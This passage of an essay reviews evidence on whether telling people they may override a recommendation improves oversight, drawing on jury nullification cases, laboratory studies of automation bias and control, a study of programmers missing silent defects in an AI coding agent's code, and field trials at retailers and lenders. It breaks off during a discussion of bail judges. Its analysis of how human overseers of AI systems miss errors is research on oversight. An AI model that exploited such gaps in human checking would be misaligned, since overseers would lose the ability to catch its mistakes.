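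The racist acquittals are much better evidence about the power itself than about the effect of telling jurors they have it. Jurors who wanted to free a lynch mob did not need a judge to tell them they could vote "not guilty", and, as Bazelon pointed out, judges' silence did not stop them. But these cases don't rule out that an official announcement could have made matters worse by giving hesitant jurors an excuse.

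They are also a warning about relying on supervisors to catch abuse by AI overseers. A supervisor can reverse an improper override, whereas no court could reverse an acquittal, but the supervisor will do so only if they don't share the prejudice behind it. In much of the South, the officials who should have checked the jury agreed with it.

### Lawyers who plan for nullification

Verdicts may show only a small part of the power's effect, because lawyers try to predict what jurors will do. Anna Offit, a law professor, studied federal prosecutors between 2013 and 2017 for *Prosecuting in the Shadow of the Jury* (2019). She found that even a remote chance of facing a jury made them think harder about whether their cases were fair.

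Her later article, *The Specter of Jury Nullification*, addresses nullification directly, drawing on observation and interviews with prosecutors and defence lawyers. It begins with the case of Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accused of fatally shooting the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The case revived public debate about nullification, but a law professor quoted by Syracuse University College of Law thought Mangione's jury very unlikely to nullify, because people who hate insurance companies don't necessarily approve of murder.

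Offit found that lawyers consider the risk of nullification when deciding on charges and negotiating guilty pleas. How much it matters to them depends on the type of case and the local community. If prosecutors drop or reduce the charges that jurors would find most unfair, fewer juries will have a reason to nullify. The threat of nullification could therefore partly explain the low rate that Hannaford-Agor and Hans found. The same mechanism did harm in the lynching cases, where prosecutors gave up on just cases because they expected unjust acquittals.

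Offit thinks the effect is mostly good. She proposes that judges in every trial tell jurors that the law protects their right to acquit and that nobody can punish them for it. This instruction would be closer to a plain notice than those in most mock-jury experiments, which also invited jurors to consult their feelings. But her evidence comes from how lawyers behave when judges discourage nullification, so it doesn't show how jurors would respond to her instruction.

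American courts show little sign of adopting the idea. Before a child pornography trial due to begin in October 2018, federal judge Stefan Underhill told the lawyers that the case "calls for jury nullification". He had refused to instruct the jurors about the power, but would not rule out letting them hear about the long mandatory sentence. Tuccille reports that a divided appeals court rebuked him in December 2019.

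### England and the woman with the placard

In English law, the same power is called "jury equity", and a recent case depended on the difference between informing jurors of the power and encouraging them to use it. In March 2023 Trudi Warner, a retired social worker, stood outside a London court where climate protesters were about to go on trial. She held a placard telling jurors that they had "an absolute right to acquit a defendant according to your conscience". The Solicitor General, one of the government's senior lawyers, tried to prosecute her for contempt of court.

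In *HM Solicitor General v Warner*, Saini (2024) refused permission. He ruled that urging people to take a course of action differs from informing them that it is arguably open to them, and that Warner had only informed them. She had not approached anyone or commented on the defendants, and he described her as "a human billboard". Her placard carried much the same message as the tablet about the Penn and Mead jury that jurors walk past at the Old Bailey. The government appealed but dropped the case in August 2024.

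Both sides agreed that nobody taking part in a trial, including judges and lawyers, may invite jurors to use the power or even tell them about it, and the ruling did not change that. In the protesters' trial, the judge had told the jury that the people with the signs were wrong about the law, and that jurors who were sure of guilt "have to convict". But no English judge may direct a jury to convict, and Saini held that Warner's placard was accurate.

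English jurors can therefore learn about the power from a stranger in the street and then hear an official deny it. This makes some sense if the main danger of a notice is that it implies approval, because a stranger cannot approve anything on the court's behalf. But jurors have to guess whom to believe, and those who trust the judge most will be the least likely to find out what they may do. A caseworker would be in the same position if a colleague said staff can override the risk score but the training manual said they must follow it.

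## What do laboratory experiments show about people who can overrule a recommendation?

The most direct test would randomly choose which AI overseers to tell about their authority to override, when all of them have it. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though psychologists have done the equivalent with mock jurors. The nearest laboratory experiments with recommendations vary other things, such as who has the final say, whether people can adjust the advice, or what they hear about the AI's mistakes. These experiments can still test parts of the argument, beginning with the suspicion that people with power will want to use it.

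### Do people like control for its own sake?

Overseers might override too readily because they enjoy being in charge. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested whether people keep control when giving it up would earn them more money. Most of the 504 participants were students in Zurich. In the main experiment, they played ten rounds of a card game in pairs, with a new partner each round. Player A started each round with the final say, and player B could only recommend.

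1. Both players see 36 cards. One lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one is A's favourite, one is B's favourite, and the other 33 pay nothing.
2. A decides whether to keep the right to choose a card or give it to B for that round.
3. Each player privately decides how hard to search. An effort of 45 out of 100 buys a 45% chance of seeing every card and costs about 5 points. An effort of 90 costs about 20.
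4. The player without the final say recommends a card.
5. The player with the final say chooses one, and both receive whatever it pays them.

A favourite card paid its owner 40 points. In the version that most favoured giving up control, B's favourite also paid A 35 points, while A's favourite paid B only 20. If A gave up control, B had good reason to search hard, A could spend less on searching, and A got only 5 points less from B's favourite than from A's own. Anyone in A's position who cared only about money should therefore always have given up control, which raised A's expected payoff from 23.3 points to 25.6.

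Players in A's position gave up control only 42.7% of the time, and 35.5% of the time in another version where the expected gain was smaller. In the first version, those who gave up control earned 26.6 points on average, compared with 18.4 for those who kept it.

The researchers asked players how hard they expected B to search. In 92% of the cases where players kept control, their own forecasts implied that they would have done better by handing it over, so underestimating B doesn't fully explain their choice. Practice helped only a little. In a longer game with even stronger reasons to hand over control, players did so 56.5% of the time in the last 25 of 50 rounds. Hating to be overruled seems to be part of the explanation. Players who gave up control, found the best card for themselves and then watched B choose a different one were less likely to give up control in the next round.

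Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this preference in money. They first found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping control and handing it over. They then turned the two options into lotteries with the same prizes and chances, in which nobody controlled anything, and asked for the smallest certain payment the participant would accept in place of each. Someone who cares only about money should value the two lotteries equally. Most participants put a higher value on the lottery that matched handing over control, so they had been giving up money to keep control.

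This is good evidence that people like having authority, but weak evidence that they will overuse it. In the card game, players who had the final say but hadn't seen the cards followed their partner's recommendation about 95% of the time, even though they could have picked a different card just to exercise their power.

The game made restraint easy, though. Players who hadn't seen the cards knew they had no information, and a blind pick was worth only about 2 points to A on average, compared with 10 for the face-up card. A doctor looking at a scan always has some opinion, and can't so easily tell whether it is worth anything. Players who had seen the cards picked their own favourite at least 97% of the time, whatever their partner recommended. The rules allowed this, so it wasn't abuse, but it suggests that overseers are likely to put their own interests first when they gain personally from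 overriding, like a caseworker who can avoid an investigation by dropping a report.

The results on effort give more support to notices. Players with the final say searched harder than was in their financial interest, and players without it searched too little. Depending on the version of the game, 30% to 50% of those without the final say didn't search at all, even though a little searching cost almost nothing. An overseer who wrongly believes that a risk score is binding is in much the same position, so a notice might well lead them to study the file more closely. But we can't assume that the effect would be as large, because a notice changes only what people believe about their authority, while the game changed who actually had it.

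### Permission to adjust an algorithm

People's liking for control can also make them rely more overall on an algorithm if they can override it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. They chose the model considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, even if they could make only very limited changes.

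It also made their forecasts more accurate, though the modifications themselves may not have been any good. The model was better than the people, so someone who used it and made a few small, bad changes could still do much better than someone who ignored it.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) looked at the quality of the changes. In it, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, predicted how well other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. For each prediction, the students could get an estimate either from a model developed for the earlier studies or from another person. The researchers had selected human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told the students, correctly, that both sources were equally good and were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some students had to accept the estimate, and others could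 adjust it.

Students who couldn't adjust the model's estimate chose to use the model 66% of the time. Letting students adjust the estimate raised this rate by 7 percentage points, much less than the earlier studies suggested, perhaps because these students already liked algorithms. Students who could adjust the estimate were also more confident in their predictions.

The students made the predictions less accurate by adjusting them. They were less likely to change an estimate that was far from the truth than one that was nearly right, and when they did change a very bad estimate, they tended to change it by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the students failed as an emergency brake, which is the main thing people want from human oversight.

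A pupil with good grades and ambitious parents might do terribly on the test. The model would predict a high score and be badly wrong, but a student who reads the same profile would probably find the prediction reasonable. Another prediction may look odd but be much closer to the truth. If the worst estimates raise less doubt than the better ones, people who act on their doubts will mostly change the better ones, however much doubt they need before changing an estimate.

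The main problem was that the students misdirected their adjustments, though they also overused the power to adjust in the strict sense that their changes did more harm than good. They adjusted the model's estimates less than they adjusted the human ones. Persuading them to make fewer changes would at best have restored the model's accuracy and left its worst errors in place. A notice that encouraged more changes of the same kind would have done further harm.

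This result may not apply to overseers who have information the system lacks. The students had little information beyond a short profile, whereas the Colorado child-protection teams could read the current allegation, which their risk score didn't use. A team that departs from the score because of a serious new allegation has a much better reason than a student who thinks an estimate looks a bit high.

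In other laboratory studies, people assisted by a highly accurate system did worse than the system would have done alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* collects examples from baggage screening, face matching and medical diagnosis. The article suggests that people responsible for a decision need to feel useful, and that merely approving the system's output feels wrong to them.

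If so, this is one way a notice could cause overuse. Overseers who read "You may override this score" might take it as a hint that a good overseer sometimes does. But the need to feel useful is only the article's best explanation. Doing worse than the system alone doesn't prove it, because people who overestimate their own judgement would also do worse.

### Warnings about the AI's mistakes

Some experiments vary a message to the people who review an AI's recommendations, but the message is about the AI, not about their authority. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three of these. Participants pretended to be doctors and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of the first 60 samples, and participants could follow or ignore it. The AI was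 wrong on 10 of them, all with the same mixture of cells. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments recruited 198 and 243 people online. Some read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". In the third experiment, another group read the warning but classified every sample without the AI. The table gives the average error rate during the first 60 samples on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

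| Experiment | Message about the AI | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| First | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| Second | General warning | 17% |
| Second | No warning | 30% |
| Third | General warning | 32% |
| Third | No warning | 35% |
| Third | General warning, but no AI assistance | 4% |

In the first experiment, reading that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong seemed to make people more sceptical without leading them to make many wrong overrides. They copied fewer than half as many of the AI's errors as people who read nothing. On the 50 samples that the AI got right, their error rate was under 2%, compared with 1% for those who read nothing.

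However, the task was very easy, because the correct answer was on the screen, and people without the AI rarely missed it. A warning that made participants look at the sample properly was enough to fix the problem. Many overseers could study a file for an hour and still not know whether the AI was right. If they became more sceptical, they would probably make more wrong overrides as well as more correct ones.

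Telling people the AI's error rate seemed to work better than telling them its success rate, although the two messages contain the same information. Vicente and Matute therefore recommend emphasising the risk of error. That may be sensible, but the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but this time it made no significant difference while the AI was on. Across both experiments, people copied about 24% of the AI's errors with the warning and 32% without it. Even those who had read the warning did far worse than people who had never seen the AI's recommendations.

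In the third experiment, the AI also influenced people after it stopped making recommendations. People who had used it without a warning still made errors on 24% of the samples that it used to get wrong, compared with 15% for people who had read the warning and 6% for people who had never used the AI. The paper presents this as evidence that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias. That may be true, but the difference between 24% and 15% wasn't statistically significant.

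This side effect of underusing overrides is worrying for AI oversight because overseers who follow a system's mistakes for long enough may begin to make the same mistakes unaided. They will then have less reason to doubt the system when it repeats them.

A warning like this gives people a reason to doubt the AI, whereas a notice of authority tells them they may act on doubts they already have. The participants didn't need that permission, because they entered every diagnosis themselves and could see they were free to disagree. An agency that puts both messages on the same screen can't tell which one changed its overseers' behaviour.

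In an experiment that Vicente and Matute describe, Vered and colleagues (2023) told participants that an AI's advice was not always correct and that they could modify or contradict it. The participants followed its incorrect recommendations anyway. So telling people they can overrule an AI, even while warning them that it can be wrong, doesn't eliminate automation bias. We can't conclude that telling them had no effect, though, because that would require a comparison with people who had the same freedom but hadn't been told about it.

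An older approach is to tell people they will have to answer for their decisions. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people in a simulated flying task showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This message has an advantage over a plain notice because it discourages both careless overriding and careless agreement, but it loses that advantage if overseers have to justify only their overrides.

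### Feeling responsible

Being told they may override the system also reminds overseers that they are partly responsible for the outcome. Judge Leventhal thought this burden was unfair to jurors, but many people want AI overseers to feel responsible, hoping they will be more careful.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility depends on the choices available to them. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone facing problems such as bad weather. Each video came with six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some participants could choose any of the six, while for others an AI system had blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos. In the last, the drone crashed whatever the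 participant did, so that everyone experienced a failure they might feel responsible for.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six, so even a very limited choice was enough to produce a full sense of responsibility.

Having a choice of actions didn't lead to better decisions. Participants with only one available action were the most accurate, since the AI had in effect chosen for them, and those with two were no more accurate than those with six. An organisation could therefore give its overseers a token choice, make them feel fully responsible, and get worse results than if it had let the system decide. Faas and colleagues warn designers against this kind of pseudo-choice.

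Participants with one available action could veto it, but rejecting everything couldn't save the drone, and they did so in only about 3% of their decisions. In each of the other groups, the figure was below 2%. Reminding overseers of a power like this would probably change very little. Overseers have a useful choice only if stopping the system leads to something better, such as a safe landing or a second opinion.

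The participants watched videos at home, and no real drone was at risk. They reported how responsible they felt in a questionnaire, and people may find it easier to accept blame for an imaginary crash. The comparison between groups is therefore more informative than the level of responsibility participants reported.

### Overseers who know their power and still miss errors

Programmers who work with an AI coding agent know they can change the code it writes. If lack of permission were the main obstacle to good oversight, these programmers should be excellent overseers.

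Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent on six short Python tasks each. On two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. On two others, it made a mistake that caused an automatic check to fail, with a comment that explained the problem. On the last two, it made a mistake that the check didn't catch, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them in the instructions that passing the check didn't guarantee that the code was correct.

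Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they left a defect in place, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the code beyond running the compulsory check, but often in ways that couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent to check its own work would necessarily expose this. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance wasn't zero.

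The researchers traced where the participants' checking failed. In 40 cases, participants tested something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 and fixed it in 26. They found and fixed two more defects in other ways.

Telling most of these people that they could override the system would have made no difference, because they had almost no doubts to act on. Programming knowledge seemed to matter more. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

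Feedback may have helped as well. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they were better at recognising defects. Unlike a notice, this feedback showed people that their own checking had failed. But some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from working out what the researchers were testing. One participant said that a failed task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

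Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a mistake that the automatic check had caught, but in only 1 of 11 when they did one task with correct code in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it could easily be misleading. If it is right, a message that overseers read once during training is unlikely to keep them alert for months, since even seeing a mistake themselves didn't keep these participants alert for two tasks.

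### How to run the missing experiment

In all these experiments, people who could reject the AI's recommendations knew that they could, so the results indicate how overseers behave once they know about their power. On this evidence, they leave many errors in place and don't reliably correct the worst ones. The experiments don't show how people behave when they think they have to follow the system, and those are the people for whom a notice should matter most.

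A fairly cheap experiment could test how telling people they may override an AI affects their decisions. Researchers could reuse the tissue samples, fill in the AI's diagnosis in advance, and tell only half the participants that they may change it. They would then count how many of the AI's 10 errors participants caught and how many of its 50 correct diagnoses they wrongly changed. If the notice had about as much effect as the general warning did across the second and third experiments, roughly 320 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Vicente and Matute paid their online participants about £1.30 each, so payments would total around £830 at the same rate.

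The researchers should also make some of the samples hard to classify, because in an easy task even people who became much more willing to override would make few wrong overrides. If nearly everyone without the notice guessed that they could change the diagnosis, finding no difference between the groups would be weak evidence about offices where staff believe they can't override the system. The experiment could detect only overuse, not abuse, because people classifying tissue samples have no grudge to act on.

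## What happened when firms switched managers' overrides on or off?

Several firms have run experiments in which they let some of their managers' overrides take effect, discarded others at random, and compared the results. These managers already knew they were allowed to override the software, and often did, so the experiments don't test the effect of telling them. An experiment that does is still missing.

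By switching managers' overrides on or off, a firm can measure what they are worth. This is hard to learn any other way, because when a manager cuts a price, nobody sees what would have happened at the old one. The comparison doesn't test the effect of telling people about their power, since the managers learn nothing new about it. But it is still relevant to notices, because if overrides usually lose money, a notice that leads to more of them is a risk. The extra overrides may differ from the existing ones, though. They could come from staff who had strong doubts but thought they had to obey, or from staff who had only weak doubts and had been right to hold back.

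### A car-parts retailer and its buyers

A US car parts retailer used software to flag products that sold too poorly to justify their shelf space. Its buyers could override the software and keep a flagged product, which they did more than half the time. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the buyers were right. The retailer carried out their overrides in randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University (2021), where Kushwaha was a professor.

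The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products in their growth stage. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are mature or in decline. For example, if growth-stage products had brought in a tenth of the profit, the overrides would have had to reduce profit on everything else by about 9%.

New parts have no sales history for the software to learn from, but buyers can ask the manufacturers about demand. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer orders parts from the manufacturers, so they see demand before the retailer does. Buyers told the researchers that they talk to these suppliers all the time. These conversations plausibly explain why the buyers did well on new parts, but the experiment randomised only the overrides, so it did not test this explanation. The buyers may also have done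 well partly because the software was so poor at judging new parts.

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes an observational study of both wrong and missed overrides at a car-parts retailer. Managers overrode the stocking software in 48% of decisions, including 38% of all decisions where they probably shouldn't have. In another 10%, they left a recommendation alone that they could have improved. So roughly four in five overrides were wrong, and the managers caught only about half of the software's errors. On these figures, the software alone would have been wrong in about 20% of decisions, compared with 48% after the managers' overrides. The estimates can't be exact because nobody can observe how well a part would have sold in a store that didn't stock it.

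### Zalando's discounts

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, lets software set most of its prices. Category managers, each responsible for one part of the range, can override a price, but only to lower it. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report two trials in which Zalando blocked overrides for randomly chosen groups of products. Managers were overriding about 7% of prices at the time.

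The first trial was deliberately cautious. Zalando didn't want to lose good overrides, so it ranked them in advance and experimented only on the worse half. The ranking used tools the company already had:

1. The software forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 levels of discount.
2. The company compares the profit margin it expects at the manager's price with the margin it expects at the software's price.
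3. It ranks the overrides by the difference.

As an invented example, suppose a jacket costs Zalando €50, the software prices it at €80 and a manager wants to charge €65. If the forecast is 100 sales at €80, the expected profit at that price is €3,000, counting only the margin on each jacket. If the forecast at €65 is 120 sales, the override should reduce profit to €1,800. If it is 250 sales, the override should raise profit to €3,750, so it would rank far higher than in the first case.

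The first trial covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and the managers didn't know about it. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked every override in the treated group, good or bad. The table shows the effect of blocking overrides.

| Overrides blocked | Products measured | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: predicted worse half | Overridden | +30% | −60% | +237% |
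| Second trial: all | Whole range | −0.3% | −4%* | −4%* |
| Second trial: all | Overridden | +14% | −38% | −13%* |
| Second trial: all | Overridden, predicted worse half | +14% | −21% | +11%* |
| Second trial: all | Overridden, predicted better half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

*Not statistically significant.

The 237% rise in profit is less impressive than it looks because the managers' discounts must have left these products earning almost nothing or losing money. Otherwise, profit couldn't have risen that much while revenue fell by 60%. A 15-day trial is also too short to show what happened to the clothes that stayed in the warehouse. Managers sometimes discount a product because Zalando has too much of it, and not discounting it may lead to losses months later.

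In the second trial, blocking every override had no clear effect on profit. For the overridden products, the result is compatible with anything from a 29% fall in profit to a 4% rise, so the overrides may still have had value. The effect also varied between overrides. Blocking those that ranked in the better half cut profit by about a third, so the managers who made them had been making the company money.

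The evidence against the worse half of overrides is less consistent. Blocking them was very profitable in the first trial, but the gain in the second was small enough to be chance. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to the second trial having less data. The discounts in the first trial were also much deeper, judging by how far prices rose without them, so managers may have been using overrides differently in the two trials.

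The software may have been unable to choose the manager's price, even when the forecast favoured it, because Zalando limits how deeply the software can discount and how fast it can change a price. These limits reduce the damage a bad forecast can do, but managers can go beyond them. Huelden and colleagues think the best overrides were those where the manager judged the usual limit too tight and the forecast supported that judgement.

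The ranking is therefore good at finding one kind of useful override but poor at finding those based on information that isn't yet in the sales data. If a manager notices a new fashion early, their override will disagree with the forecast and be ranked low. The low-ranked overrides in the first trial did harm on average, but some may have been very good. Screening out low-ranked overrides as a safeguard could therefore block useful ones too.

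Many overrides went wrong because managers always proposed the same discount for a product in every country, while the software could set a different one in each. This is understandable, since an average category has about 39,000 products, but a discount that suits Germany may waste money elsewhere. A second group of managers had to approve the changes, in batches that could contain thousands of products, but they checked only the overall level of discount, so they would rarely have caught a bad price on an individual product.

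Zalando has since changed its software for sales campaigns so that staff choose how much long-term profit to give up for revenue today, though they can still step in by hand when something unforeseen happens. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 tests of the new software, which earned about 6% more profit than the previous mixture of algorithms, manual analysis and rules of thumb, with similar revenue. The new software replaced the old software as well as much of the manual work, so the 6% doesn't isolate the effect of human overrides.

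### A slider for lenders

Firms that sell to other firms often let them pay later, which makes the seller a lender. Credit2B, a credit-information company, uses a neural network to recommend how much credit each customer should get. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with the company on an experiment with 428 of these lenders, reported in *Machine + Man*. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half could move a slider to raise or lower the recommended credit line. The others saw only the recommendation.

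Lenders with the slider departed from the model's recommendations by 18% more than lenders without it. Their customers' payments and credit scores also improved more over the next three months. The extra improvement came entirely from private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. The lenders' judgement had no detectable benefit for customers with public information available to the model.

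When lenders were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more future orders. *Machine plus man* (2020), the published version, also reports larger increases in sales orders for lenders with the slider. The model predicted late payment, but a supplier may accept some late payment to win business. Overrides that were bad by the model's measure may therefore have been good for business, though three months is too short to tell.

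This experiment comes closer than the others to testing the effect of telling people they may override, because Credit2B also announced the slider by email, in a website banner and in a webinar. Before the slider, many lenders' employers had limited how far lenders could depart from the recommendation, and some had required them to follow it. The trial therefore combined a new tool, an announcement of it and advice to use it, and their effects can't be separated. The advice told lenders to move the slider if they had private information about a customer, which is a much narrower invitation than "Override it whenever you think it right". No group received the slider without that advice, so the trial can't show whether naming a good reason made the overrides better.

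Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, has tested encouragement more directly. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Encouraging people to examine a recommendation could make them better at spotting errors, while encouraging them to reject it mainly lowers their threshold for doing so.

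### Two overrides per machine

The most useful recent trial varied how many overrides people could make. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 553 workers at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines. Software decided how much of each product to put in a machine. One group had to accept its decisions, another could override them freely, and a third could reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine.

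| Rule | Stock, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm |

Workers whose overrides were limited removed about two-thirds as much stock as workers without a limit, without losing sales. They were better at choosing which products to override. A worker with 10 doubts about a machine and only two overrides has to decide which doubts are strongest, and Zhao and colleagues found that people could do this reasonably well. The benefits were largest for experienced workers and, as with the car parts, for products in their growth stage.

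This is the clearest evidence of overuse in any of the firms, because the limit in effect raised the workers' threshold for overriding the software, and the results improved. It is also evidence against removing the power to override, since workers with two overrides did better than the software alone.

Overseers can also step in too late. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Some of them supervised an AI agent that answered routine queries, and could take over a conversation at any time. The company randomised who had the agent, so the trial doesn't measure the value of taking over itself. Overall, the agent shortened conversations but substantially lowered customers' ratings of the ones it could handle.

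When the software handed over a problem that the AI agent couldn't handle, the human usually maintained quality. When it handed over because the customer was already upset, the human did less well and put in less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Workers who took over on their own initiative, before the customer's anger had set in, limited the damage. Angry customers would probably give anyone poor ratings, so timing doesn't explain all of this difference. But workers who know they can take over and wait for an alarm before doing so may gain little from that power.

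### Old habits at Zara

The clearest example of habit comes from the fashion retailer Zara, which didn't run a randomised trial. In 2008 it tested software that recommended prices for its clearance sales, and revenue rose by almost 6%. It then gave the software to managers around the world and left the final decision to them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that in the winter of 2010 managers followed the recommendation 61% of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% of the time where a franchise owned them.

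Before the software arrived, managers had cut the price of anything that looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. Many kept doing so afterwards, often reducing prices that the software had recommended leaving alone. Cutting prices to sell everything can lower revenue, even though selling out feels like success. A shop that sells 90 of its 100 shirts at €15 takes €1,350, while one that sells all 100 at €12 takes €1,200.

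Zara paid these managers in proportion to revenue, so they were probably losing money by overriding. Showing them the revenue measure that the software was maximising made no detectable difference. A year later, the company added each manager's own result on that measure from the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers followed about 9.5 percentage points more of the recommendations. All countries got the change at once, so the estimate depends on comparing franchises with Zara's own shops. If the estimate is right, it supports the part of Judge Leventhal's argument about speed limits that says people with full discretion still respond to a reference point. Zara could supply one without taking any authority away from its managers.

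Habit seems to explain many of the bad overrides in these firms, including the uniform discounts at Zalando. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes another company, where store managers kept delaying orders that the software recommended and rushing to place orders that it didn't. Overconfidence is the other common explanation. Huelden and colleagues think it contributed at Zalando, where managers said in interviews that they distrusted an algorithm when they couldn't see how it worked, but none of these experiments measured overconfidence.

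The good overrides mostly came from people who had information the software lacked, such as what suppliers were saying about a new part or how a small private firm was really doing. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, similarly found that loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database. The exception is Zalando, where the best overrides agreed with the forecast.

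### Overuse, abuse and pay

Most of this looks like overuse in good faith. A Zara manager who clears the shelves at the expense of their own bonus isn't cheating anyone. The buyers who kept old car parts may have been stubborn, but they were entitled to make that judgement, and nothing suggests they had an improper reason.

Overrides made for convenience are harder to judge. In a Japanese trial, workers who filled drinks machines received an algorithm's advice on which products to stock. They had incentives to increase sales but were still unwilling to follow the advice, mainly, they said, because of the extra work, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). By the definition used here, this is abuse if the workers weren't entitled to put their own effort ahead of sales. However, an algorithm that ignores the extra work may be recommending changes that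 aren't worth making. The firm could settle the question by deciding how much effort an extra sale is worth and telling the workers.

Pressure from other people can also lead managers to use overrides for the wrong purpose. At the car-parts retailer that FM magazine describes, some stores belonged to independent owners. Managers said these owners seemed more careful with their cash and saw the software as a sales ploy. Managers overrode it no more often for these stores than for the company's own, so the override rate alone would not have revealed a problem. But 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced the stock, compared with 7% for company stores, and the decisions got worse as a result. The managers were favouring the owners over the accuracy of the forecast, which comes close to abuse, although the stock tied up the owners' money.

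Lenders have a similar problem when a loan officer gains from approving a loan that the firm would be better off refusing. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters. The gap was wider at the cut-off points where such conflicts were most likely. The experiment compared people with a machine, so it did not directly test overrides, but an underwriter who could overrule the machine would face the same temptation. At the Chinese small-business lender, too, officers contributed less where their interests differed from the firm's.

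Pay can also discourage people from using an override well. Alibaba gave its workers a quality bonus on the conversations they handled entirely themselves. It paid them by volume for the kind that the AI agent could handle, whether the worker or the agent did the work. A worker who took over from the agent and spent 10 minutes calming a customer earned no more than one who ended the conversation quickly. That probably affected how hard workers tried.

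None of the trials with coats, car parts and vending machines looked for prejudice, which had much less room to affect those decisions than it does in lending. One lender in the Credit2B survey wrote, "I've developed a rapport with certain clients", and was more comfortable with them than the score suggested. That rapport might provide the private knowledge that made the slider useful. It might also be a liking for people who remind the lender of themselves, and a better repayment record across the whole portfolio wouldn't reveal which customers had lost credit because of that preference.

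## How good are the overrides of judges and caseworkers?

Judge Bazelon claimed that conscientious people can be trusted with such a power. Judges and child-protection workers are a better test of that claim than shop managers, because they are trained officials who decide about people's liberty and safety and know they may depart from a risk score. If they generally override well, a notice that leads to more overriding should do little harm.

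The most detailed evidence comes from bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges saw a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The law allowed them to consider only these two risks, and the paper calls either outcome misconduct. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally took less than five minutes.

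The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Because it recommended release for about 84% of defendants, harsh overrides slightly outnumbered lenient ones.

### Comparing judges who see similar defendants

Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved, so Angelova and colleagues compared judges to estimate how the algorithm's own choices would have turned out. The court assigned cases by shift, so judges on similar shifts saw similar defendants, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The method has six steps:

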